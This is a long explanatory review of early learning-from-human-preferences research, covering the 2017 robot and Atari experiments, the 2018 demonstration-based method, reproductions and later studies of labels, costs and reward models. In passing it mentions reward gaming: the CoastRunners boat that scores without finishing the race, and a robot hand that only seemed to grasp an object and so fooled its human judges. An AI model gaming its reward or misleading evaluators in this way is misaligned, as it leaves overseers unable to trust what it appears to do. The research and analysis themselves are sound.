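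Much of their evidence comes from survey research, and they know of no study that has measured fatigue in this kind of training. They do have figures for disagreement. Researchers and hired annotators agreed on 38 percent of judgments in one language task and 46 percent in another. The researchers agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time on a small subset, so carelessness by the hired annotators doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

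Some of these problems appear in the Atari experiments. In 2018, the oracle labelled clips every 100,000 steps, but people labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, so the agent trained about twelve times as long between batches of new labels. No pair of clips is hard for the oracle to compare, either. In *Enduro*, it could separate two clips that differed by a single point, which a person watching could hardly do. The 2017 method chose pairs on which the reward models disagreed, and such pairs may also confuse people. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that people often had difficulty with the pairs such algorithms choose, so it let them skip pairs and chose more pairs at random.

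Kaufmann and colleagues also object to comparing methods by the number of labels they need, since a person may take much longer to give one method's labels than another's. Only experiments with people can measure that time.

Newer simulated annotators are less perfect. *PB²* (2025), for example, uses one that becomes inconsistent when two stretches of behaviour are very similar. This imitates the difficulty people have with close comparisons, but not the errors they make from boredom or misreading an instruction.

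### Three claims that the experiments can support

The oracle runs are evidence that an agent can learn a game without direct access to its score. Even in these runs, though, outscoring a random player is not enough to show this. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with neither the score nor the end-of-episode signal, rewarding them only for reaching situations they predicted badly. The better version still outscored a random player in 75 percent of the games. Because exploring alone earns some points, it is more useful to compare the agent with one trained on the real score, and to compare agents trained with more and fewer labels.

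Only the runs with human annotators test the separate claim that an agent can learn from a person who knows the game. Besides their five minutes of practice, the contractors had instructions explaining what counted as good and bad play. For *Breakout*, good play meant hitting the ball, breaking blocks and not letting the ball fall. People who knew the scoring wrote these instructions, which came close to describing how to score points. Agents trained on the contractors' labels generally did about as well as those trained on the oracle's, or somewhat worse, so short clips and a brief explanation were often enough to convey the main things the score rewards.

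Christiano and colleagues developed the method to learn goals that no score expresses. Their examples include the backflip and an *Enduro* agent that keeps level with other cars. The researchers did the labelling for these tasks themselves. They had no true reward to grade the agents by, so the most practically important claim about the method has no numerical test. Instead, they described the goal in words, had a person judge the result and published videos.

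### Why a score might be low

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a poor score. Only the first two can arise with the synthetic oracle, so using it helps narrow down the cause.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The reward model fits badly | Its predictions do not follow the true reward over the same stretches of play |
| The agent optimises badly | The predictions follow the true reward, but the score is still low |
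| Some labels are wrong | An oracle run gets worse when the experimenters add random mistakes |
| The annotator wants something other than the score | A human run falls further behind an oracle run than mistakes can explain |

For the first check, Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted reward against true reward over 25 and over 1,000 steps. With a perfect reward model, every point would fall on a straight line. Most games came reasonably close with oracle labels, so the researchers ruled out a bad fit as the main problem in those games.

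Fit to the labels alone would have been a worse guide than the game score. In *Enduro*, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value because the model did not capture the one-point differences that the oracle had labelled. But the model had captured important events such as crashes, and the agent played well.

Separating the last two causes is harder. Ibarz and colleagues put the human error rate at 5 to 10 percent and found that random mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games. But people's mistakes are not random and probably cluster on difficult pairs. If a mistake means any label that contradicts the score, the error rate also includes labels from annotators who understood the clips but wanted something other than a higher score.

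The plots also compare people and the oracle on unequal terms. The oracle's reward model came from the best of several runs and had extra labels generated automatically from the demonstrations, while the human one came from the only run available and had no such labels.

Later work still faced this difficulty. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that grading an agent gives no way to tell a wrong reward from a failure to optimise it, and no information about behaviour in even a slightly different environment. They propose a distance that compares two reward functions directly. *STARC* (2023) develops another, partly because training an agent just to evaluate a reward takes so much computation. But Michaud and colleagues point out that such comparisons need a true reward, which is missing in the tasks where people need a learned one.

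*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) adds that an agent trained alongside its reward model may do well even if the finished reward model cannot train a new agent from scratch. A high score is therefore evidence about the whole training process rather than about the final reward model.

### When the agent did what the annotator asked

The fourth cause is not necessarily a fault. The *Enduro* agent that keeps level with other cars is an extreme case. The game rewards overtaking, so this agent scores lower as it gets better at doing what its annotator wants. Nobody would grade it by the game score, since the researchers had stated their different goal in advance.

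An annotator who is supposed to teach the ordinary game may also have a different goal without saying so. If they prefer cautious play to a risky attempt at more points, an agent that learned this preference perfectly would get a low score, and we couldn't tell from the score whether it had misunderstood them. An agent could also score high and still disappoint its annotator, as the *CoastRunners* boat would disappoint anyone who wanted it to finish the race. The direct check would be to show the finished agent to the person who trained it and ask whether this is what they meant. Both teams instead used the score to judge the agents that contractors trained.

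## Simulated robots, 2017: eight standard tasks and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues began with simulated robots whose true reward was a known formula, so they could measure how well an agent did when it couldn't see that reward. They took eight tasks from Gym. In five, a body has to travel to the right: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a half-cheetah (a flat running robot with a front leg and a back leg) and a four-legged ant. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. The last two tasks are to balance one or two pendulums on a moving cart. They included the single pendulum for comparison because it is about as complex as the tasks in earlier research on learning from human feedback.

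For each task, they trained separate agents on 700 labels from people, on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from the synthetic oracle, and on the true reward. Each curve is an average of five runs, except the human-label curves, which each show a single run. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person needs between 35 minutes and an hour to provide 700 labels.

Contractors who knew neither the robots nor the algorithm labelled six of the tasks. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and the half-cheetah because time was short. Progress on the hopper was uneven, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to one contractor who did not follow the usual labelling schedule.

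Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty from the rewards. Gym's formulas penalise large torques, the turning forces that the agent applies at the joints, but annotators can't see torque in a video and so couldn't have taught this penalty. Removing it was reasonable for a test of the method, but it left only the parts of the reward that were visible on screen. Someone who wanted a robot to save energy would struggle to teach it that from clips.

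Most of the reward formulas were weighted sums of distances, positions and speeds, and none contained anything more complicated than a square. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler way of learning the reward would have been enough for these tasks. They say they used a neural network so that the method would also work on tasks with more complicated rewards.

### Near parity at 700 labels, and a surprise at 1,400

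On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than the oracle's synthetic labels. They were equally efficient on some tasks and half as efficient on the worst, where 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones.

Agents trained on a learned reward had similar average results to agents trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable and their results varied more. This makes the human results in particular less reliable, because they come from a single run and we can't tell whether a good result was due to the annotator or to luck.

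With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, because it gives positive rewards to whatever usually comes before high reward.

The method could produce this effect because a label covers a whole clip of 1.5 seconds. Suppose a hopper crouches before each leap. The formula rewards only the forward movement, but the crouch appears mostly in clips that also contain a leap, and those clips tend to win comparisons. The reward model may then learn to reward the crouch too. An agent that trains on this reward immediately gets credit for crouching, without having to learn that the crouch made the leap possible.

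An anonymous conference reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper did not find this satisfying. The oracle's labels come from the true reward, so the reviewer expected them to do strictly worse than that reward, and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The labels can't contain more information about the goal than the true reward does, but an agent can have complete information and still learn badly from it, as the Atari agents with unclipped scores sometimes did. So did the robot agents whose reward models learned from exact totals, even though totals contain more information than comparisons.

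The reviewer's objection therefore doesn't rule out better shaping, but there are other possible explanations. The conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues mentions two: small changes in the relative size of rewards, and the entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping actions varied. According to the appendix, they added this bonus when agents learned from the reward model. If the agents with the true reward didn't get it, the two groups differed in how much they explored as well as in their reward. A control run with the true reward and the same bonus would have shown whether the bonus mattered.

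McKinney and colleagues used the half-cheetah, with synthetic labels, to test whether a better-shaped reward also helps a new agent that starts from nothing. They learned a reward while training one agent, froze the reward, and used it to train new agents from scratch. They did ten reward-learning runs for each setting and trained five new agents per run. When the original agent trained longer between rounds of labelling, it ran better, but the new agents did worse on the true reward.

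McKinney and colleagues looked at the clips behind these rewards. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps, most clips showed it already running well, and few showed the transition from bad running to good. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range more evenly. They hypothesize that the reward model from the longer training had overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to agents that couldn't yet run well.

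This counts against the idea that the finished reward model is a better version of the formula. The 2017 agents may have benefited from a reward that changed as they improved, with each version suited to their current level. The two experiments also used different learning algorithms, and new agents don't always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used preferences to correct handcrafted rewards. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, although the glucose agent got worse when it trained for much longer.

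### The ant, and a reward written in English

On the ant, human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions to the contractors, which put standing upright first and, failing that, keeping the robot's centre as high as possible. Speed to the right mattered only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was not as useful.

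They don't say why the bonus was weaker, but the two rules differ in ways that could explain it. When a bonus is added to speed, a fast ant lying on its back can score higher than a slow one on its feet. Under the contractors' rule, the ant on its feet always ranks higher. Their rule also ranks two fallen ants by the height of their bodies, so an agent that can't yet stand can learn to get closer to standing.

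The result compares two different rewards more than it compares people with programs. The oracle labelled clips by the formula with the weak bonus, while the contractors followed a rule that put standing first. An oracle programmed with the contractors' rule might have done just as well, but Christiano and colleagues report no such run. Chance may also have contributed, since there was only one human run. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, attributes such cases to the human shaping the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward. On the ant, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions probably did that shaping.

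The other instructions are just as specific. For the hopper, the contractors had to find the joint nearest the pointed end and prefer the clip in which that joint moved further right. They read that "moving to the left is worse than not moving at all". If the clips were roughly tied, they had to choose the one in which the joint was higher. These criteria closely follow the standard hopper reward, with forward speed first and height in place of the bonus for not falling over.

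Under the instruction for the double pendulum, being high for a while and low for a while was worse than being in between the whole time. A contractor would be unlikely to conclude this from watching pendulums, but it follows from a formula that squares the distance from the target. A pendulum that spends half of a clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 has an average squared distance of 2, while one that stays at distance 1 has an average of 1. With plain distance, the two would tie. Whoever wrote the instruction seems to have based it on the squared distance. Reacher had a similar rule.

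So the instructions were largely a handcrafted reward in words. The researchers chose what mattered (position, height, speed) and in what order, much as earlier researchers had chosen hand-coded features, but they did not have to choose the coefficients. A formula for the hopper must specify how much height is worth a metre of progress. The instruction leaves this to the contractor, who decides case by case when two robots are "roughly tied". The reward model then had to learn which of the robot's measurements the instruction referred to.

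*Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a later tutorial by the crowdsourcing company Toloka, recommends thinking of the instruction as a definition of the reward in natural language instead of mathematics. Workers first had to match the author's answers on at least 80 percent of a set of practice comparisons, and the system banned those who often disagreed with the majority. These checks are a sensible way to get consistent labels, but they also remove people whose own preferences differ from the instruction. Like the 2017 contractors' labels, the labels collected this way are evidence that people can accurately pass on somebody else's goal.

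### Removing one component at a time

Christiano and colleagues then removed components of the method one at a time, using 700 synthetic labels and five runs for each version.

| Change | Reported result on the robots |
|---|---|
| Single frames instead of clips | Large drop; matching the original would have taken significantly more comparisons |
| Exact totals instead of comparisons | Much worse |
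| Random pairs instead of pairs on which the reward models disagree | Better on some tasks |
| One reward model instead of three, with random pairs | Plotted, but not discussed in the text |
| No L2 penalty on large weights | Plotted, but not discussed in the text |

They also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, which did badly.

The single-frame test probably understates how much clips help people. The oracle can calculate a reward from one frame because the simulator supplies the robot's speed, but a person looking at a still picture of a hopper can't tell whether it is moving forwards or backwards.

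The varying size of the rewards probably hurt performance when the reward model learned from exact totals. The model was trained to minimise the squared error, which gives large values far more influence. A 10 percent error on a clip worth 100 adds 100 to the squared error, but on a clip worth 1 it adds only 0.01. Training therefore does little to correct errors in small differences, even if an agent early in training needs those differences to learn. The totals came from a program, so this experiment did not test how consistently people can give scores.

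The test of a single reward model also used randomly chosen pairs, so it changed two things at once. It also measured only the agent that trained alongside the reward, and McKinney and colleagues later found that this can hide a benefit of averaging several models. In a small grid world with two rooms that rewarded staying in the inner one, the original agent did equally well with one reward model or an average of five. But new agents trained on the frozen average all did at least as well as the original. With a single frozen model, almost as many new agents did substantially worse than the original as did substantially better. The original agents had rarely visited the outer room, so a single model sometimes predicted high rewards there by accident. Averaging made these accidental peaks smaller.

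### A backflip from 900 comparisons

With the same settings, Christiano and colleagues then taught the hopper to do backflips, a task with no reward function, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's post, it practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. Each comparison used two 1.5-second clips, so the annotator saw at most 45 minutes of video, about 1 percent of the practice.

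The hopper moves in only two dimensions, so it can't fall sideways, and a backflip is easier for it than for a robot with a full body. But the standard task makes a backflip impossible because an episode ends when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), according to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page for the current version of the toolkit. Christiano and colleagues had already removed such rules from their eight tasks.

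For comparison, OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. In mathematical notation, it is

r = ω (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b)

The Farama Foundation's list of the hopper's measurements makes it possible to read each term:

| Term | What it measures | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| ω | How fast the torso is rotating backwards | Turning backwards; forward rotation makes it negative |
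| h | Height of the torso | Rotating in the air instead of on the ground |
| p | Torque times rotation speed, added up over the three joints | Driving the joints hard in the direction they are already moving |
| b | Speed of the torso to the left | Travelling backwards during the flip |

The rotation speed multiplies all the other terms, so a robot that does not rotate gets nothing, however high it jumps. If the terms were added instead, the agent could collect reward for height by standing still. At 5 radians per second, leaving aside p and b, the reward is 5 × 1.375 = 6.9 at a height of 1.25 metres, where the torso starts, and 5 × 1.15 = 5.8 at half a metre. The term p is close to the opposite of the penalty in the standard hopper reward, because a backflip needs a powerful push.

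The formula has no term for landing. Rotation speed summed over time is the angle turned, so the constant 1 adds the same total for every complete backward turn, whether the robot lands on its foot or its head. A good landing raises the reward only by letting the robot jump again. OpenAI reports that the formula worked but that the result was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from comparisons, which may be partly because the formula leaves out landing. An annotator who sees a clumsy landing can mark it down without having anticipated it, whereas the programmer has to notice the problem, find a way to measure it and choose a weight.

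A programmer or a language model can easily leave something out of a reward function. *Text2Reward* (2023), which uses a language model to write reward functions, includes its code for a hopper backflip. The code doesn't distinguish a backflip from a front flip. It rewards the speed at which the foot joint turns, in either direction, and multiplies the penalty for moving backwards by ten.

The reward model for the robots scored each step separately, so it could reward rotating backwards in mid-air but could not take into account how many rotations the robot had already made. *Preference Transformer* (2023) tried to teach the hopper a double backflip, for which the reward has to depend on that number. An agent with a single-step reward failed to learn the move, but one whose reward model took earlier steps into account succeeded with 300 comparisons.

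Christiano and colleagues also trained the half-cheetah to move forward on one leg, with 800 comparisons in under an hour, and a car in *Enduro* to keep level with traffic. *PEBBLE* (2021), which developed a method that needs fewer labels, used comparisons to correct one-legged walking. A walker trained on its handcrafted reward reached the maximum score using only one leg. The researchers wanted a more natural gait, and 200 comparisons were enough to get it to use both legs.

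### Judging a backflip by eye

The backflip video shows that an agent can learn a backflip without a formula, but not how often a new run would succeed. Christiano and colleagues don't report the number of attempts. OpenAI later released code for the method, called RL-Teacher, which OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes as less than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. The documentation, *rl-teacher*, shows a hopper doing a backflip, a walker as a ballerina and a tap-dancing cheetah, and states that all the videos are cherry-picked.

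The researchers who labelled the backflip clips knew how the reward model learned, and could have favoured a clip that was a useful step towards a flip when neither clip in a pair showed one. DeepMind's post about the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), says that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough, and includes the backflip among its examples. The paper doesn't support this for the backflip, because no contractor labelled those clips.

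The same people also judged the result against a formula they had written themselves. The two hours were one team's time on one trick, and a programmer with more practice at flips might have needed less. Showing both videos to people who didn't know which was which would have been a better test of elegance. Those viewers could still have been fooled by appearances, since a robot hand in the same project only seemed to grasp an object. That risk is small for the hopper because the whole flip is visible from the side. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* reports that Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, described the results at the time as limited to very simple environments.

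Later work makes it less likely that the backflip was a fluke. *PEBBLE* taught the hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. The Toloka tutorial used crowd workers to teach flips, which comes closer to testing whether non-experts can do it. But its code is set to request 9,000 comparisons, ten times as many as the original researchers needed, and the only result is again a video.

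## Seven Atari games, 2017

After the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues turned to the seven Atari games that Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013: *BeamRider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Pong*, *Q\*bert*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. The games were harder for the reward model because it had to find everything relevant in the picture, whereas in the robot tasks it received positions and speeds as numbers.

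In each game, one agent learned from 5,500 labels given by contractors. The comparisons were agents trained on the oracle's labels and A2C agents trained on the real score, clipped in the usual way. Results for both comparisons are averages of three runs, while each result for human labels comes from a single run, as with the robots.

The paper's text gives the numbers of synthetic labels as 350, 700 and 1,400, but these are the numbers from the robot experiments and were probably copied by mistake. Every Atari run began with 500 labels on a random agent's behavior, which is more than 350, and the paper then reports results for runs with 3,300 labels.

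### Results with the oracle's labels

On *BeamRider* and *Pong*, agents trained on synthetic labels matched A2C or came close to it, even with only 3,300 labels. On *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, they learned more slowly but ended up near A2C's level. On *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, they never caught up but still improved a great deal. Many cleared the first level of *Space Invaders*, and in *Breakout* they reached 20 points, or 50 with enough labels. Christiano and colleagues don't explain why these two games were harder.

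All runs stopped at 50 million steps, but the learning rate was scheduled to reach zero at 80 million. It was still at three-eighths of its starting value when training ended, so the slower agents might have kept improving.

"Near the level of A2C" means very different things in different games. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists average scores for a random player and for a person, and *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (2019) trained A2C on the real score for 10 million steps:

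| Game | Random player | Person | A2C after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 255 | 14,961 | 3,032 |
| *Breakout* | 1.6 | 27.9 | 303 |
| *Pong* | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| *Seaquest* | 216 | 40,426 | 1,714 |

The 2017 agents trained for five times as many steps, so their A2C scores may have been higher than those in the table. But the table suggests that an agent could match A2C on *Seaquest* and still play very badly by human standards, since A2C had about 4 percent of the person's score. On *Breakout*, an agent with 50 points would beat the person in the table but have only a sixth of A2C's score. The comparison with A2C measures how much an agent loses by learning from labels instead of the score, which was the purpose of the experiment, but it doesn't measure how well the agent plays.

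### Human labels in *Q\*bert* and *Enduro*

In most games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They worked clearly better in one game and clearly worse in another.

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and finishes a level by landing on every block to change its colour. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Agents trained on synthetic labels approached A2C's score, so the reward model and the learning algorithm could both handle the game, and the problem seems to lie in the human labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of *Q\*bert* may be confusing and hard to evaluate, which is plausible because a 1.7-second clip shows only a few hops and the contractors had to notice which of them changed a block. The agent trained on human labels was run only once, so bad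 luck is also possible.

In *Enduro*, training on the contractors' labels worked better than training on the real score. A2C has difficulty with this game because an agent that steers at random seldom overtakes another car, so it has few successes to learn from. Synthetic labels had the same problem, because they were based only on the score and gave no credit for getting into position to overtake. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which amounts to reward shaping.

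This differs from the ant, where the researchers' instructions had put standing upright first. For *Enduro*, the researchers told contractors only to prefer passing cars and not being passed, so the contractors seem to have supplied the shaping themselves. This is probably the best evidence in the 2017 experiments that an annotator can add something useful that is missing from both the score and the instructions.

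Christiano and colleagues note that the *Enduro* results were comparable to those of DQN, which learns from the score. Since a different algorithm could do as well without human help, the results aren't evidence that the score is a bad reward. The contractors' feedback made up for a weakness in A2C's exploration.

### Why human labels counted for less

In the other games, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40 percent fewer. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with each other, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so labels bunched up in narrow parts of the game. They thought better organisation could fix the last two problems. They didn't test any of these explanations, and the conference version leaves them out.

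The labels could have been considerably bunched, because contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet while the agent kept playing for about a day. At three to five seconds a comparison, one person working without a break produces 3,000 labels in two and a half to four hours. During that time the agent plays between 5 and 9 million of its 50 million steps. Since the reward model kept only the latest 3,000 labels, all of them would then come from that stretch of training until somebody took the next slot. The oracle avoided this problem because it answered immediately and on schedule.

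If contractors labeled clips incorrectly, they needed better instructions or longer clips, but if their labels only came at uneven times, the agent could have paused to wait for them. An oracle run with labels delayed to match a contractor's schedule would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of mistakes.

### What the annotators saw, and what it cost

Contractors saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55 percent. That is about 5 hours of playing time out of 926.

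Published figures differ on the share of the agent's behaviour that received feedback. The preprint gives "less than 1%", which fits the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues give "about 0.1%" in the abstract of the conference version, and DeepMind's blog post also gives around 0.1 percent, but for Atari this is too low by a factor of five. Dividing the 275,000 steps by the emulator's 200 million frames gives a similar figure, 0.14 percent, but this mixes units, because each step in a clip also covers four frames. None of the three sources explains how its figure was calculated.

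Christiano and colleagues also write that learning a separate reward model reduces the interaction needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. In the Atari experiments, the agent played 182 steps for every step a person watched, or about 9,100 steps for every label. A factor of a thousand falls between these two ratios, so the estimate is reasonable as a round number.

They estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours, or about $36 of work at the US minimum wage. A virtual machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, so the day of training cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, because the computing cost nearly as much as the human labeling.

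Five hours is a fairly optimistic estimate. At the reported three to five seconds per comparison, 5,500 labels take 4.6 to 7.6 hours and cost $33 to $55 at the same wage. This leaves out the contractors' practice time and the researchers' work in running the scheme. More importantly, the estimate only applies to tasks that almost anybody can judge after five minutes of play. If the annotators had to be experts, such as surgeons, labour would make up most of the cost.

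In DeepMind's post, Leike and two of his co-authors wrote that having to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips would "need to be reduced" for real-world problems. The paper's conference version drops both the cost estimate and the remark about diminishing returns. The method has since been used mainly for language models, where *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes collecting preferences as a critical bottleneck.

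### Driving level with the traffic

Christiano and colleagues also used *Enduro* to teach an agent to stay level with other cars, even though the score penalises this.

The researchers made roughly 1,300 comparisons to train the agent, which played 4 million frames of *Enduro*. It learned to keep almost perfectly level with the traffic for "a substantial fraction of the episode", though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The game's scenery changes with the weather and the time of day, and the reward model predicts rewards only from the images on screen.

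The instructions for contractors also cover this task. The car should avoid both passing and being passed, and "not having any around is OK too". By that rule a car alone on an empty road is acceptable, so an agent could in principle satisfy the annotator by keeping away from traffic. The agent evidently didn't do this, but the rule shows how easily a goal can become looser when someone has to turn it into a choice between two clips.

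The annotator also saw a much larger share of the agent's behaviour than in the ordinary games. The 1,300 pairs contain up to 65,000 steps. If the 4 million frames are emulator frames, they make 1 million steps, and the annotator reviewed up to 6.5 percent of them. If "frames" means steps, the annotator reviewed up to 1.6 percent. Both figures are above the "less than 1%" in the abstract, though the review took little human time.

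As with the backflip, the evidence is a description and a video. Counting the cars the agent passed and the cars that passed it would have been easy and would have shown what "a substantial fraction" meant.

### Changing the Atari method

Christiano and colleagues repeated their tests of individual components on Atari, with 5,500 synthetic labels and three runs for nearly every version. They discuss these results only briefly.

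The most informative test trained the reward model on exact reward totals instead of comparisons. This had worked badly on the robots. On Atari, where clipping meant that the model effectively had to predict only the sign of a reward, neither method was consistently better. That removes one argument for using comparisons on Atari, but not the argument that people give comparisons more consistently than scores.

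The plots also cover random pairs, a single reward model, and training without the penalty on large weights, but the researchers draw no separate conclusion about any of these for Atari. Labels collected only at the start again did badly, and in *Pong* they led to endless rallies. The researchers found that people could often compare longer Atari clips more easily because they show more context. That fits their explanation for *Q\*bert*, where longer clips would have been worth trying.

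### Two accounts of the same results

DeepMind and OpenAI announced the work within a day of each other in June 2017, but their summaries give different impressions of the results. OpenAI wrote that agents could achieve "strong and sometimes superhuman performance" in many of the environments. In DeepMind's summary, Leike and colleagues wrote that the method was superhuman in *Enduro* and comparable to standard reinforcement learning in other games, but that in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all".

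Both statements are defensible, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the method because it lists the failures. But its claim about *Breakout* is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 50 points achieved with synthetic labels, since a random player scores fewer than two. The claim probably refers to the run with human labels, which the paper's text doesn't discuss separately.

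OpenAI's post uses *Breakout* as an example of success. It includes animations of agents playing, with a bar at the side showing the approval predicted by the reward model. OpenAI takes these as evidence that agents learned to anticipate rewards in *Breakout* and *Pong*, to recover from crashes in *Enduro* and to value oxygen in *Seaquest*. These claims are about the reward model's predictions, which can be correct even when the agent fails to collect the reward. In the 2018 experiments, which used DQN instead of A2C, the *Seaquest* agents never learned to surface for air.

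### A reproduction from scratch

Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 method as a side project and described it in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He successfully trained agents to move a dot to the centre of a square and play *Pong* using synthetic labels, and to keep level with other cars in *Enduro* using human labels. He used a version of *Enduro* with a time limit so that the weather never changed, which avoided the problem with backgrounds. Training the *Enduro* agent took about two and a half hours, including an hour for the first 500 comparisons.

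His version left out much of the original design. He used one reward model instead of three, chose pairs at random, collected labels at a constant rate, and dropped both the penalty on large weights and the allowance for random answers. In early trials, training had seemed more likely to succeed with random pairs than with pairs on which several models disagreed. So the basic idea seems fairly robust to these details, at least on *Pong*, one of the two games where the original agents had come closest to A2C. He didn't attempt the games where those agents had struggled.

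Rahtz also reported that the learned reward in *Pong* seemed to include a small bonus whenever the agent hit the ball, even though the labels came from the score. This was his impression from a graph. It fits Christiano and colleagues' suggestion, made about the robots, that labels on whole clips spread credit to the actions that come before a point. In *Enduro*, he ended up labelling nearly every position a car could have on the track, so it was unclear whether the network had generalised or memorised the examples.

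He spent about eight months getting this far, having expected three, and about $850 on computing. He lost a couple of those months to a single mistake. He trained the policy and the reward model on the same images, but forgot to normalise them (rescale their pixel values) for the reward model. Agents failed to learn, but he had no reason to suspect the reward model because it still predicted the preferences with good accuracy. He found the cause almost by accident, after noticing that a simple environment worked much better when he gave the network the difference between frames, which removes the background.

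Accuracy was a poor guide because it depends only on which of two clips gets the higher total reward. An agent learns from the reward at every step, and two reward models that rank the clips equally well can give very different rewards at each step. Rahtz ran into this again with dropout. He had switched off different parts of the network for the two clips in a pair, which looked like an error, since the network should treat both clips alike. When he switched off the same parts for both, prediction accuracy did not change, but training stopped working.

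The last surprise came when he reran a successful experiment with identical settings, and the agent learned to move a dot to the centre of a square in only one of three attempts. This task was far simpler than any Atari game, and his implementation may have been less stable than the original. Still, his result is a reason to be careful with the 2017 results for human labels, because a second run might have gone differently for either the failure on *Q\*bert* or the success on *Enduro*.

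### Later attempts at Atari from preferences

Others who rebuilt the method have also found the games difficult. One short implementation, written for teaching, pauses training while it waits for the annotator. Its agent learned to return the ball in *Pong* only in the lower half of the screen. The developers thought longer training would probably have helped, but they didn't try it.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) tested human labels on five Atari games in a different way. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded play instead of playing for themselves, and crowd workers supplied 2,000 comparisons per game. The average scores for three of the games were:

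| Game | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| *Breakout* | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| *Enduro* | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |

The paper concludes that crowd workers' labels consistently beat synthetic ones, possibly because people notice details that a simple total of the reward leaves out. That would reverse the 2017 result, but the evidence is weak. In *Boxing* and *Enduro*, the difference was smaller than the variation among the three runs. Only *Breakout* shows a large gap, and even the agents with the true reward varied widely there, with a standard deviation of 42 points. The crowd workers also labeled fixed recordings, so unlike the contractors in 2017, they couldn't respond to what the agent was learning.

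Even when a program supplies the preferences, someone has to decide what counts as good play. *BeamRider* was one of the easiest games for the 2017 method, yet *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) describes preferences for it as "difficult to design". Only torpedoes can defeat the boss at the end of a level, and the player has a limited number of them, so the score alone is an incomplete measure of how well someone is playing. The paper therefore adds the length of each stretch of play to its score and prefers the stretch with the higher sum, on the grounds that a player always benefits from living longer. Christiano and colleagues had made a similar judgment when they gave their oracle a penalty for the end of a game.

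The 2017 procedure is still used outside Atari. In one test, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows it to train an ensemble of three models on simulated robots. The training data are 100,000 comparisons drawn at random from 500 recorded attempts, about 18 times as many comparisons as the contractors made for each Atari game.

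## Nine Atari games with demonstrations added, 2018

Ibarz and colleagues saw two problems with starting from random play, as the 2017 Atari agents did. An agent that moves at random reaches few parts of a game, so the clips look much alike and give an annotator little to compare. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour by their estimate. At their assumed rate of 750 labels an hour, a person provides fewer than 1,200 bits even if every answer is completely unpredictable.

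Demonstrations help with both problems. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of dangerous rooms, the researchers had 20 minutes of recorded play. The recordings contain 17,949 moves, each chosen from 18 actions, so they hold at most 75,000 bits of information. The actual amount is much lower because most moves are easy to guess from the one before. But the recordings also show the agent parts of the maze that it would almost never reach by chance.

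### Imitation first, then 500 rounds

The 2018 training protocol has seven steps:

1. An expert records several games.
2. The agent trains on the recordings for 20,000 batches and learns to imitate the expert. The reward model is still untrained, so its small random rewards only add noise.
3. The agent plays, and the annotator labels 500 pairs of clips from this play.
4. In some runs, a program adds autolabels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 3 with a random clip from the recordings and labels the recording as better. This gives 1,000 extra labels without any human work.
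5. The reward model trains on the labels for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs.
6. The agent trains on the recordings again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from a trained model.
7. The main phase consists of 500 rounds. In each round the agent plays 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the annotator labels some randomly chosen pairs from this play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches.

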